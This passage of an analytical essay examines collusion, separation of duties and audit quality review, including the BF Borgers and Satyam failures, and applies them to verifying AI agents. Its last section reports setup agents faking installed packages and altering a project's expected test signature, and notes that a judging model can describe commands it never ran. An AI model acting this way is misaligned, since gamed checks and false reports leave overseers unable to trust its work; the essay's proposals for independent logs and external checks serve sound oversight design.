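The sample is also biased. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. Choosing the largest case probably raises the share of cases involving collusion. Leaving out undiscovered frauds may lower it, since people who cover for each other should be harder to catch. Geography also affects the overall share, because the United States and Canada supplied 43% of the cases and had one of the lowest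 rates of collusion.

A company that separates duties well will prevent many thefts by individuals, so collusion will make up a larger share of the thefts that remain. A high share of collusion therefore does not mean that separation of duties fails. Measuring the benefit would require comparing fraud rates in similar companies with and without the control, and a survey of known frauds includes no companies without fraud.

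### When collusion pays

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) gave economists their basic model of the problem. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker whose productivity the owner cannot observe. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of that productivity, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. A worker who would lose from an honest report may therefore pay the supervisor to hide the proof. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor enough for such reports that a bribe is no longer worthwhile for the worker. SetupX's Prosecutor has similar discretion, since the Judge tests the charges it files but is never shown any it withholds.

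Some invented numbers show how a reward can work. Suppose the purchasing manager needs the bookkeeper's help to steal $50,000. There is a 10% chance that the company discovers the fraud, in which case each of them suffers a penalty worth $200,000, counting lost wages, legal costs and any repayment. If $G$ is the gain, $n$ the number of conspirators, $p$ the chance of detection and $F$ the penalty for each, the expected amount left to share is

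$$S = G - npF = 50{,}000 - 2 \times 0.1 \times 200{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

Two people who care only about money have a reason to go ahead with the scheme if they can share $10,000. But if the company offers the bookkeeper $15,000 for reporting the manager's proposal, the bookkeeper will join only for a share worth at least $15,000 after allowing for the risk of punishment. The whole scheme is worth only $10,000, so the manager could not offer that much without losing money. Any reward above $10,000 would have the same effect. If either of them could claim the reward by reporting the other, anything above $5,000 would be enough, because the two would together want more than $10,000 to stay silent.

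The result depends heavily on the chance of detection. At 5%, the pair has $30,000 to share and the $15,000 reward no longer stops them. At 12.5%, they have nothing to share and the company needs no reward. Requiring a third accomplice has a similar effect to raising the chance of detection, because the extra $20,000 expected penalty turns the $10,000 surplus into a $10,000 loss. This is a reason to divide the work of making a payment among more people, even when any of them might be dishonest.

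The formula also offers another explanation for the figures in ACFE's survey. Under these penalties, a theft must bring in more than $20,000 to be worthwhile for one person, $40,000 for two, and $60,000 for three. Individuals would then commit most small thefts, and the median loss would rise with the number of perpetrators even if accomplices didn't make thefts any larger.

Few organisations seem to offer whistleblowers cash rewards. In ACFE's survey, 8% of the defrauded organisations in the Asia-Pacific region and 8% in Latin America and the Caribbean did. Yet tips uncovered 43% of all the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees, so many people evidently report fraud for other reasons. Rewards also give a dishonest employee a motive to accuse an innocent colleague, so a company that pays them needs someone to test the accusation first, as the Judge does in SetupX.

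### Why heavier penalties can make bribery worse

In the example, a heavier penalty makes collusion less attractive before the theft but can make it more attractive afterwards. Suppose the manager forged a delivery note and took the $50,000 alone, and the bookkeeper has just noticed. A report would cost the manager $200,000 for certain, while silence leaves a 10% chance of the same penalty, an expected cost of $20,000. The bookkeeper's silence is therefore worth up to $180,000 to the manager. The bookkeeper would want at least $35,000 to stay silent, $15,000 for the forgone reward and $20,000 for the risk of being punished too. The manager can pay that out of the stolen money.

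If the company doubles the penalty for both, the bookkeeper's silence becomes worth up to $360,000 to the manager, while the minimum bribe the bookkeeper would accept rises only to $55,000. The manager may not have $360,000, but he now has a stronger reason to find it. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows in a formal model of a manager and an auditor that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer, and therefore the cost of preventing collusion. In that model, deterring managers as strongly as possible is not the best policy, even when the company could impose unlimited punishments and audit at no cost.

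They also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best arrangement may be to use the internal auditor routinely and send in the external one at random, since even occasional outside audits increase the risk for a corrupt pair. However, the model assumes that the external auditor is honest, so a company relying on this result would have to find one who is.

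In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) later dropped that assumption and asked what an owner can do if every available checker would take a bribe. With one checker, the owner has to match the largest bribe the manager could pay, and so gives the checker everything the check recovers. With two checkers who examine the same manager and report at the same time, the owner can reward a checker only for exposing the other's false report, and punish the one who lied.

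Suppose the manager stands to gain $50,000 and can therefore offer each checker at most $25,000. The owner sets the reward at $30,000 and the punishment at the equivalent of $40,000. The first checker's results are then:

| | Second checker tells the truth | Second checker lies |
|---|---|---|
| First checker tells the truth | $0 | $30,000 |
| First checker lies | −$15,000 | $25,000 |

In both columns, the first checker does better by telling the truth, and the second checker faces the same choice. Both should therefore report honestly, in which case the owner pays no reward. The scheme only needs a reward larger than each bribe and a punishment at least as large.

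The scheme's other conditions are harder to meet in an office. Kofman and Lawarrée point out that the two checkers must not communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same people interact repeatedly. Employees in an accounts department talk every day and handle similar invoices every week. SetupX does not fit the scheme either, because the Judge reads the Prosecutor's charges before deciding and so does not report independently.

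Two checkers also cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the owner could send the second only some of the time. They found that this cannot stop collusion if the checkers always know whether they are first or second, or if they never know. It can if the owner sometimes tells the second checker that they are second, and the manager cannot tell when. A checker who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can earn the reward for certain, so they will want a larger bribe than the manager can profitably pay. Clark and Wilson used uncertainty more simply, by choosing at random who handles a transaction. If only one of a company's ten bookkeepers is corrupt, a dishonest manager's invoice reaches that accomplice one time in ten.

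A company might reasonably decide not to prevent all collusion. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) observe in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to pay both to refuse bribes, even though the honest ones would refuse anyway. If most auditors are honest, tolerating the occasional bribe can be cheaper. In the model in *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure*, adding an internal control can leave the owner and the employees worse off in total when employees can collude fairly easily, even though output improves.

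A supervisor can collude without making a false report. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish paying a supervisor to misreport a finding from paying the supervisor in advance to stop looking. The second kind leaves no hidden evidence to discover later. In their model, the owner can ignore this second kind if supervision takes little effort and is likely to produce information. A company can make checks easier, for example by having its software show the order, the delivery record and the invoice side by side.

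### Separate people with something to lose

These controls work only if the company has actually divided the duties among different people. Payment software checks only accounts and passwords, so a treasurer who knows the bookkeeper's password can satisfy every rule in the system alone. The separation also fails if two employees have different logins but one tells the other what to click.

The people must also have separate interests. A bookkeeper who reports to the purchasing manager may expect to lose a promotion by speaking up. If that loss is worth $10,000, the $15,000 reward leaves a net gain of only $5,000, which the pair in the example can afford to forgo. Relatives and old friends may value each other's gains almost as much as their own, which also weakens the control. It is unclear whether two instances of one language model have separate interests.

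Finally, each person needs something to lose. An employee with a long career ahead usually does, but one who plans to leave the country before the next reconciliation may not. If only the bookkeeper would face the $200,000 penalty, the expected surplus in the example rises from $10,000 to $30,000. The manager can then offer the bookkeeper a share worth more than the $15,000 reward and still profit.

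## Who gathers evidence and who signs in a financial audit

In a financial audit, the engagement partner helps collect the evidence, weighs it and signs. The engagement quality reviewer is the only one who takes no part in collecting it. SetupX's split between Prosecutor and Judge therefore differs from the relationship between junior audit staff and the partner who signs.

### The engagement partner's two jobs

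Suppose a firm is auditing the manufacturer that bought the pumps, and the manufacturer's largest customer owes it $4 million. If the customer is unlikely to pay, the manufacturer has to record a loss. A junior auditor writes to the customer to confirm the debt and looks for payments made since the end of the year. A more experienced colleague reads the results and writes a memo concluding that the customer will pay. The engagement partner may never have opened a bank statement, so at first glance the audit seems to separate collecting evidence from judging it.

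The PCAOB's *AS 1201*, a standard on supervision, gives the partner a much larger role. The partner, with help from other supervisors on the team, must tell the auditors what each test is for, how and when to do it, how much to test, and what problems to expect. The auditors must bring significant issues to their supervisors, who also review the finished work. The partner can delegate much of this, but must personally read enough of the documentation to determine whether it supports the opinion.

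Outside the United States, many auditors follow *International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)*, or ISA 220, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). National bodies adopt the IAASB's standards, as the Philippine standard-setter did in AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021), which reproduces the full text. ISA 220 requires the partner to be involved throughout the audit, enough to have a basis for deciding whether the team's judgments and conclusions are appropriate. In a simple audit, the partner may do all the work alone. The same person then collects all the evidence and decides on the opinion, so auditing does not depend on keeping the two tasks separate.

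Combining evidence collection with final judgment makes practical sense because how much evidence is enough depends on what the evidence shows. If the customer confirms only $3 million of the debt, someone has to decide whether to examine the delivery records, write to other customers or question the sales department. The person responsible for the opinion has the most reason to choose well. A partner who could only accept or reject a finished file would be limited to the tests someone else had chosen.

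The arrangement also has a weakness, since a partner who planned the tests will tend to think they were the right ones. Team members offer some protection, because the PCAOB requires each of them to raise any disagreement they consider significant. But they work for the partner, whose opinion of them may affect their careers. A check by someone outside the team avoids that problem.

### Who may review an audit

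The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires an engagement quality review for every audit under the PCAOB's rules and for reviews of interim accounts. The reviewer must know enough about accounting and auditing to have led the audit, and must be independent of the client. A reviewer from the same firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position, so that a subordinate is not judging the engagement partner. The firm can also use an outside reviewer.

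An engagement partner may not review either of the next two audits of the same client. A partner who last led the 2025 audit must therefore wait until the 2028 audit, though certain small firms are exempt. The rule exists because audits of one company build on each other. If the partner accepted the customer's excuse for paying late during the 2025 audit, a reviewer who questions the $4 million debt in 2026 may have to conclude that the earlier decision was wrong, which will be easier for someone other than that partner.

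The reviewer may not make decisions for the team or take over any of its responsibilities. A reviewer who thinks the manufacturer should write off half the debt can say so and withhold approval, but the team must work out the new figure. Otherwise the reviewer would be reviewing their own work. In a December 2022 enforcement case, the PCAOB found that a reviewer had lost his objectivity on two audits by carrying out audit tests and preparing the working papers himself.

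Financial auditing separates evidence gathering from judgment at the quality review. The quality reviewer may only judge, whereas the engagement partner may also gather evidence.

### How the review works

The reviewer works mainly by talking with the partner and other team members and by reading the team's documentation. The PCAOB lists what the reviewer must evaluate this way, starting with planning, which includes the amount the team treated as material. If the team set that amount at $5 million, it might have decided that a $4 million debt needed little attention, so a reviewer who thinks the amount is too high has found a problem that affects much of the audit.

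The reviewer also considers the significant risks, meaning those that need special attention in the audit, and what the team did about them. The reviewer then looks at the errors the team found in the accounts, including those the client refused to correct, and any weaknesses in the client's internal controls. The review also includes the firm's independence from the client, whether the team consulted others on difficult questions, and the financial statements.

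The PCAOB also requires the reviewer to evaluate the team's response to "other significant risks identified by the engagement quality reviewer," so the review can go beyond the team's own list of risks. Suppose the reviewer notices that the manufacturer made a quarter of its yearly sales in the last week of December, which could mean that it recorded sales early to improve its results. The reviewer must ask how the team assessed that risk and what tests it ran, even if the team never considered it. SetupX's Judge has no such duty because it rules only on the Prosecutor's charges.

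But the *Singapore Standard on Quality Management 2* (2021) does not require the reviewer to obtain evidence to support the opinion, although the team may gather more in response to the reviewer's questions. Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA, based the standard on the IAASB's *International Standard on Quality Management (ISQM) 2, Engagement Quality Reviews*, which covers the same role internationally. In the example, the reviewer would ask about the December sales, and the team would then compare the invoices with the delivery notes. The reviewer is also not expected to determine whether the whole audit complied with the standards.

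After the review, the PCAOB allows the reviewer to approve the report only if, having taken due care, he or she "is not aware of a significant engagement deficiency". The term covers four situations:

- The team did not obtain enough appropriate evidence.
- The team reached the wrong overall conclusion.
- The report is not appropriate in the circumstances.
- The firm is not independent of the client.

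The reviewer can therefore block a report on accounts that may be correct. If the team has no good evidence that the customer can pay the $4 million, that is a deficiency even if the customer pays in full a month later.

Approval depends on what the reviewer is aware of, so a superficial review makes approval easier. The due care requirement is supposed to prevent this, and the reviewer must leave a record that an experienced outsider could follow, which inspectors can check. In June 2023, the PCAOB found that a reviewer had approved several reports without properly evaluating, among other things, how the audit teams had responded to fraud risks in large and unusual transactions.

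Under the Singapore standard, a reviewer with concerns first raises them with the engagement partner. If the partner's answer does not satisfy the reviewer, the reviewer tells another suitable person in the firm that the review cannot be completed, and the partner cannot date the report. This prevents the partner from overruling the reviewer, though it does not let the reviewer impose a different opinion.

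### A second judgment on the same file

A second opinion is most useful when it rests on separate information, and the quality reviewer is badly placed to get it. In AS 1201, the PCAOB requires the engagement partner to read the documents that the reviewer must read. This is sensible, since no partner should submit work unread, but it means that evidence reaches the reviewer mainly through the partner, whose work is under review.

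A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing if the partner has misread a complete file. A careful reviewer can also notice if the junior auditor never looked for payments after the end of the year, because the file will have no record of that test. A convincing but false record is much harder to catch. The reviewer would have to question the junior auditor or compare the file with the bank's records, and that comparison comes close to doing the team's work.

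Discussion also lets the reviewer hear from team members other than the partner, but it gives the team more chances to win the reviewer over. Singapore's standard requires firms to have a policy for cases where long discussions of a judgment threaten the reviewer's objectivity. A reviewer who helped the partner think through the $4 million debt in October will find it awkward to object to the answer in February. Yet a reviewer who first sees the file in February may have no time left to ask for more evidence, and the standards leave firms to balance these risks.

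The reviewer's interests are not fully separate either. A reviewer who is a partner in the same firm shares in its success, so losing a large client would hurt both partners. The bookkeeper who reports to the purchasing manager is in a similar position, though a reviewer of equal rank has more freedom to object.

### What changes on 15 December 2026

The PCAOB has amended AS 1220 with effect from 15 December 2026. The amended text replaces a note about each firm's quality control policies with references to QC 1000, a new standard on how firms manage audit quality. It also updates the wording about how firms decide to take on or keep a client. The reviewer's job stays the same, including the rules on discussion, documents, the two-audit wait and approval.

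The amendments were due to take effect a year earlier, but the PCAOB postponed them along with QC 1000. On 9 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) revised QC 1000, mainly to reduce its costs. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the revisions on 2 November. A week later, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation* (Prickett, 2026) reported that the December date still stands.

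One September revision does affect separation. The PCAOB dropped its requirement for an External QC Function, an outside check on a firm's quality control, before it took effect. Individual audits must still have a quality reviewer, and most reviewers will presumably still come from within the firm.

### Do the reviews catch faulty audits?

PCAOB staff used inspection and enforcement records, outside data and public comments to study what happened after the introduction of AS 1220, which the PCAOB adopted in 2009. According to the summary in the PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review*, reviewers became involved earlier in audits, and firms reconsidered whom they assigned as reviewers. The staff also found some evidence that audits improved. Reviewers spent more time on their reviews, but the increase was very small relative to total audit hours.

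The staff say their work provides no causal evidence. Audits could have improved after 2009 for many reasons, including the end of the financial crisis and pressure from inspectors on other matters. A better test would compare similar audits with and without a review over the same period, but that is hard when the rule applies to every audit. The finding about hours is perhaps the most informative, because it shows that firms strengthened the review without making it anything like a second audit.

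Inspection results are less favourable. PCAOB staff report in *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) that 37% of the firms they inspected in 2020 had deficient quality reviews, as did 42% in 2022. These are shares of firms, not of reviews, and a firm counts as deficient if the inspectors found the failures serious enough to criticise its quality control. The last two rows of the table add up the PCAOB's figures.

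| Type of audit firm | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US members of global networks | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Non-US members of global networks | 2 of 27 (7%) | 1 of 36 (3%) | 10 of 51 (20%) |
| Other firms inspected every year | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 27 of 103 (26%) | 35 of 81 (43%) | 34 of 80 (43%) |
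| Other non-US firms | 5 of 12 (42%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Auditors of broker-dealers | 42 of 65 (65%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| All firms | 81 of 218 (37%) | 71 of 191 (37%) | 86 of 207 (42%) |
| All except auditors of broker-dealers | 39 of 153 (25%) | 51 of 141 (36%) | 62 of 157 (39%) |

The PCAOB highlights a rise of 33 percentage points among the US members of global networks, but this is only two more firms out of six. The overall rate rose from 37% to 42%. More importantly, it fell among auditors of broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities, and rose from 25% to 39% among all the others.

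Even this rise is hard to interpret. The PCAOB inspects most of the smaller firms only once every three years, so the 2020 and 2022 columns cover largely different firms. Inspectors also don't choose audits at random, and they examine only parts of each one. The tables end in 2022, so they don't show whether reviews have improved since.

In 82% of the criticized cases from 2021 and 2022, the reviewer had checked the audit but missed faults that the inspectors later found. Unqualified reviewers, poor records and missing approvals each appeared in 6% of cases, and in 5% nobody had reviewed the audit.

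It is tempting to conclude that the reviews do little good. But the inspectors examine audits only after the review, which makes it impossible to tell from their figures how many faults reviewers catch. Let $m$ be the share of a firm's audits that have a significant deficiency before the review, and $r$ the share of those deficiencies that the reviewer notices and the team repairs. The share of released audits with a deficiency is then

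$$m(1-r)$$

If 40% of a firm's audits are deficient before review and the reviewers catch three quarters of them, 10% of the firm's audits are deficient on release. The rate is also 10% at a second firm where 10% are deficient before review and the reviewers catch none. An inspector would find the same rate of missed deficiencies at both firms, even though only the first firm's reviewers catch any.

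Estimating $r$ requires a record of what reviewers changed. Part of that record should already exist, because Singapore's standard requires firms to document when a reviewer notified the partner of concerns. A researcher could count how often those concerns led to more tests or a correction in the accounts. The count would probably be too low, because it would miss informal questions that the team answered on the spot.

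The PCAOB also describes what some firms do to improve their reviews. They monitor partners' workloads so that reviewers have enough time, and consider seniority and reporting lines when choosing reviewers. Some reward or penalise reviewers according to whether inspections later find deficiencies in audits they approved. This discourages reviewers from approving weak audits, but because nobody inspects the audits for unnecessary work, it also gives them a reason to demand more tests than the risk justifies.

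### How the write-up affects the reviewer

An experimenter can avoid the problem with inspection data by giving every reviewer the same file and varying one thing about it. Several researchers have done this with working papers, the documents in which auditors record their tests and conclusions. They studied what they call stylization, which means writing up the work to suit or persuade the reviewer.

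In one such experiment, auditors reviewed a memo, much like the one about the $4 million, on whether a client's major customer would pay its debt. Some read that the customer would pay and others that it would not. The memo was either neutral or slanted, and the slanted version put more emphasis on the evidence for its conclusion and less on the evidence against it. The reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted, so they evidently noticed the slant and made some allowance for it.

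A reviewer who makes allowance for a selective memo may still not recover the truth. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking the customer is as likely to pay as not, and each fact in the customer's favour doubles the odds of payment while each fact against halves them. The team found three facts of each kind, so the full evidence would leave the reviewer's estimate at 50%. A memo that mentions all three favourable facts but only one unfavourable fact would raise that estimate to 80%.

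Now suppose the reviewer suspects a slant, and thinks it equally likely that the memo is complete or that it omits two unfavourable facts. The reviewer would settle on 65%, halfway between the estimates for the two cases. That is better than 80% but still too optimistic. If the memo had been complete, the same suspicion would have made the reviewer too pessimistic. Checking the customer's payment record might solve this problem, but becoming more suspicious would not.

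Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, tested whether the way a preparer stylizes the papers affects how well reviewers detect errors in the conclusion and errors in the documentation. A preparer can improve one without the other. For example, a preparer who knows that the reviewer is strict about paperwork could document the tests on the $4 million debt flawlessly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

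The format of a memo can affect an auditor's judgment even when nobody is trying to persuade. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared three formats auditors can use to justify a judgment: supporting, balanced and component memos. As the names suggest, a supporting memo gives arguments for the conclusion, a balanced memo covers both sides, and a component memo deals with the parts of the question separately. The case concerned a client's control environment, roughly how seriously its managers take honest record-keeping, and came from a real company that had suffered a fraud. The type of memo affected the auditors' judgments, so a firm that prescribes one format for all its memos also influences their conclusions.

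Reviewers may be less alert outside the laboratory. *A field-based analysis of audit workpaper review* (2005) presents strong evidence that auditors stylize their own workpapers for their reviewers, but weaker evidence that they are aware of others doing the same to them. Reviewers have to notice a slant before they can correct for it, so they may make a smaller allowance in practice than they did in the experiment.

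The field study looked at seniors and managers, who review work inside the engagement team. A quality reviewer comes later and sees a file that several people may already have shaped for the next reader, but has less reason to trust the team and more experience than a senior. Quality reviewers may therefore be easier or harder to persuade than the reviewers in these studies.

A reviewer who doubts the memo about the $4 million debt can, in a few minutes, read the customer's confirmation letter in the file or ask the junior auditor what else came up. But a large audit contains thousands of documents, and the reviewer has time to check only a small part of them, so they will see most of the evidence only through other people's summaries.

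## BF Borgers and Satyam: two ways a separated audit failed

A second reviewer is useful only if the review happens and the documents are genuine. At BF Borgers, an American audit firm, most of these reviews never happened. At Satyam, an Indian technology company, the auditors accepted evidence about its bank accounts from the managers who had invented the balances.

### BF Borgers: approvals without a review

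On 3 May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with a fraud that affected more than 1,500 filings from January 2021 to June 2023. The SEC found that staff, on Borgers's instructions, copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and presented them as the record of the new one. The copies described planning meetings that never took place and falsely recorded that Borgers, the engagement partner, and a quality reviewer had read and approved the work.

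The firm's software let each person sign off a working paper electronically. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* and Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers With Fraud* (2024), both law firms' accounts of the order, describe one staff member using several usernames to sign for everyone. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group, the approvals of the staff auditor, the partner and the reviewer appeared within seconds of each other.

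At least 1,625 filings and other disclosures relied on BF Borgers work that had no quality reviewer. They included 336 annual and 1,039 quarterly filings by public companies, and made up at least three quarters of the filings that used the firm's work. Without admitting or denying the findings, BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024) explained that clients needed new auditors, who would have to re-audit earlier years that appeared in later annual reports.

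It is unclear how many of the clients' accounts were wrong. PCAOB inspectors examined parts of ten audits for *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) and found that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion in all ten. In one, the firm's tests had found accounting entries with no proper documents or business purpose, and the auditors did not consider what this meant for the risk of fraud. The inspectors put none of the ten in their category for opinions that had proved incorrect, but they add that they often cannot tell whether accounts are wrong because they see only the auditor's papers and what the company has published.

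The firm's workload was also a warning sign. Its public-company clients rose from 80 in 2019 to 168 in 2021, while the number of people leading audits rose from three to four. Hamilton & Associates Law Group quotes the PCAOB's finding that one partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year and one reviewer for 103. At 2,000 working hours a year, the partner would have had less than 14 hours for each audit and the reviewer about 19. Nineteen hours might be enough to review a very small company's audit, but 14 is very little for leading one.

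### What would prove that a review happened

Requiring a signed form is a limited remedy, because the form is weak proof that a review took place. Under *AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, a missing record casts doubt on whether the auditors did the work. But the presence of a record doesn't establish that they did it, since BF Borgers's files contained records of work that nobody had done. The Progressive Accountant reports that members of Satyam's audit team similarly put back-dated papers in the file before a PCAOB inspection.

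Evidence that the audit team cannot write itself is better proof of a review. An inspector could contact the named reviewer and ask which judgments they had questioned and what the team changed in response. The software could require a login that only the reviewer holds, and record which documents the reviewer opened and for how long. Three approvals within a few seconds should then trigger an alert. These measures would make a review much harder to fake, though a reviewer could still open every document without considering its contents.

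### How Satyam invented a billion dollars

Satyam sold computer services from Hyderabad, employed more than 50,000 people and had shares on the New York Stock Exchange. On 7 January 2009, its chairman, B. Ramalinga Raju, admitted that the company had reported false profits for years. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2011), its managers had staff enter 6,603 false invoices between 2003 and September 2008, some for customers that did not exist. A special login hid these invoices from the heads of the business units, who would have known their units had never done the work.

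The customers on the false invoices did not exist, so the invoices would have piled up as unpaid debts. To hide this, the managers forged bank statements showing that the payments had arrived. They also reported that much of the company's money was in fixed deposits, supposedly earning interest. The next table adds up the SEC's figures for the Bank of Baroda account and the deposits at five other banks, including interest.

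| Date | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | $316 million | $8 million |
| March 2005 | $500 million | $11 million |
| March 2006 | $651 million | $33 million |
| March 2007 | $860 million | $25 million |
| March 2008 | $1,127 million | $13 million |
| September 2008 | $1,164 million | $13 million |

Satyam had some money elsewhere, and Raju put its real cash and bank balances in September 2008 at $66 million. The SEC (2011) calculated that the invented balances made up half of the company's total assets.

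About 15% of the revenue Satyam reported over the period was false, but by the end about 99% of the money in these accounts was false, because a company spends most of its real income while invented cash accumulates on the books. Raju's letter, quoted in the Indian securities regulator's *Order in the matter of Satyam Computer Services Ltd* (2025), describes a gap that began small and grew with the company. In the July to September quarter of 2008 alone, the artificial balances rose by 5.88 billion rupees (about $125 million). An auditor might miss a false invoice among thousands of real ones, but one honest letter from a bank could have exposed the fraud.

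### Who carried the letters

Auditors obtain such letters through a procedure called confirmation. The auditor chooses which accounts to check, writes to someone at the bank who knows the balance, and asks for a written reply. If the reply differs from the company's books, the auditor finds out why. Because the company is under suspicion, the request and the reply must go directly between the auditor and the bank.

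Satyam's auditors belonged to PW India, a group of Indian affiliates of the global accounting network PwC. The PCAOB (2011) found that the auditors left it to Satyam's managers to send the banks requests to confirm the company's balances and to bring back the banks' supposed replies. This broke the PCAOB's rules and the auditors' own audit plan. The managers used forged replies to hide that the balances were false.

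The SEC (2011) found that audit teams throughout PW India routinely gave clients control of cash confirmations and rarely, if ever, checked the replies with the banks. Five of the group's firms paid $7.5 million in US penalties, could not accept new US clients for six months, and had to work under an independent monitor. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

PW India pointed out that neither American regulator had found intentional wrongdoing by its staff, though two of its partners were on trial in India at the time. But the fraud did not require the auditors' help, because managers who can write the banks' replies can deceive honest auditors.

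### Why more readers would not have found the cash

Some arithmetic makes the difference between the two failures clearer. Suppose a share $k$ of the faults in a company's accounts leaves some trace in the audit file, and each reviewer who reads the file notices such a fault with probability $r$. If $n$ reviewers read it and their oversights are independent, the share of all faults that at least one of them notices is

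$$k\,[1-(1-r)^n]$$

At BF Borgers, $n$, the number of real reviewers, was zero for most filings, so review caught nothing. If 80% of faults leave a trace and a reviewer notices half of those, one real reviewer would catch 40% of all faults, two would catch 60% and three would catch 70%. No number of reviewers could catch more than 80%, because the remaining faults leave no trace.

For Satyam's invented deposits, $k$ was close to zero as long as reviewers had only the managers' papers. The forged replies, the forged statements and the books all matched, so ten careful partners could have compared them and found no discrepancy. To raise $k$, Satyam's auditors needed evidence that the managers could not alter.

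Several banks wrote directly to Satyam's auditors without being asked, according to a New York Times report that TaxGuru reproduces. BNP Paribas put Satyam's balance in March 2007 at $11.2 million, when the company claimed $108.6 million. A year later, Citibank reported $330,172, when the company claimed $152.9 million. The auditors did not follow up on either difference.

A second review also came close to exposing the fraud. During the 2008 audit, a partner from a PwC firm outside India warned members of the Satyam team that their procedure for confirming cash appeared to have serious faults, but the team did not correct it. The SEC concluded that the fraud could have come to light that summer if the auditors had followed the proper procedure. The partner could see the weakness from how the confirmation letters had arrived, without having to recognise a forgery. A reviewer can help even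 when the evidence is false, provided they ask who supplied it and someone acts on the answer.

### The confirmation standard since 2025

The PCAOB has since rewritten its rules on confirmation. It reports that it adopted the new standard in September 2023, that the SEC approved it that December, and that it applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Its reasons, given in the Federal Register (2023), included continuing problems in inspections and enforcement cases in which auditors had broken the earlier rules, such as the duty to keep control of the confirmation process.

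Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the auditor must select the items, send each request directly to the outside party and receive the reply directly from it. If a bank sends its reply to anyone else, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again. If no direct reply comes, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered and look for other evidence. Under this rule, none of the replies that Satyam's managers handed over would have counted.

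The auditor must also watch for signs that someone has intercepted or changed a reply, such as an unexpected return address or the absence of the original request. The PCAOB notes that a blank form may give more reliable evidence than one that states the balance. An inattentive bank clerk might sign a letter that already states $152.9 million, but would have to look up the amount to fill in a blank form. Fewer recipients may reply to a blank form, however, because it takes more work.

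For cash held by a bank, the auditor may skip the letter and get the information directly from the bank's records, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. It still matters who controls the connection, because if a company employee opened the page and sent the auditor a screenshot, the evidence would again pass through the company.

Many auditors now send confirmations through electronic services, and the PCAOB applies the same reasoning to these services. The auditor has to find out how the service prevents tampering and whether those protections work. If the audited company could override them, perhaps because it owns part of the service, the auditor must not use the service.

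The standard cannot guarantee a truthful answer. A customer who has secretly agreed to help the company may confirm a debt that does not exist, so auditors must consider what they know about the other party's motives. An auditor can also ignore an honest reply, as happened with Citibank's. More than a decade after Satyam collapsed, the PCAOB's inspectors found that in one BF Borgers audit, two confirmations of revenue had come back with differences that the firm had not looked into.

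### Two questions for a pair of AI agents

The BF Borgers case suggests that any verifier with two agents should be tested on whether the second agent ran its own commands. SetupX's Judge runs its own only if the Prosecutor has filed a charge, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of SetupX's 92 passes involved no charge. A user who knows only that SetupX has a Prosecutor and a Judge could easily assume that both had checked every setup.

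The Judge's written ruling is weak proof, because a language model can describe a command it never ran. The program that runs the agents' commands can keep a better record. It should log each command, its output, the time and the agent responsible, where no agent can write. Someone must also check that the commands were relevant. If the charge was that `awx` crashes and the Judge responded by listing the files in a folder, the log entry would be genuine but the charge would remain untested.

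The operator could also give the Judge some charges that the operator already knows to be true or false. A Judge that decided by tossing a coin would get all ten of ten such charges right only about once in a thousand attempts. Unlike a log, this tests the quality of the decisions directly.

The second test, drawn from Satyam, is whether the audited agent could have shaped what those commands return. The setup agent built the container the Judge works in, so the Judge needs to consider where each answer comes from. To find out whether `awx` starts in this container, the Judge has to start it there. But the container is poor evidence that an installed package is genuine. The setup agent could have faked the package, as agents did in Matter's experiments, and could also have faked the files that give its name and version.

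The public Python package index can serve the same purpose as the bank. A checker on a separate machine could download the package from the index and compare its files with those in the container. The checker must not rely on the container's download settings, since the setup agent could have pointed them at another server. The checker could also fetch the project's tests again from the original repository. For `nonebot2`, this would have revealed that the agent had changed the expected signature.

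Rebuilding the setup in a clean container, as Li and colleagues did with HerAgent, removes changes left over from the first container. But if the installation script creates a fake package, the rebuild will create it again. The rebuild repeats the agent's work, whereas the comparison with the index uses evidence that the agent did not produce.

Some packages have no public copy, including one in Matter's tests that existed only on a company's private server. In such cases, the checker could ask the company for the file or its digital fingerprint. If the company did not reply, a checker following the PCAOB's approach would treat the question as unanswered and look for other evidence.

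## The Gujarat experiment on who pays and checks the auditor

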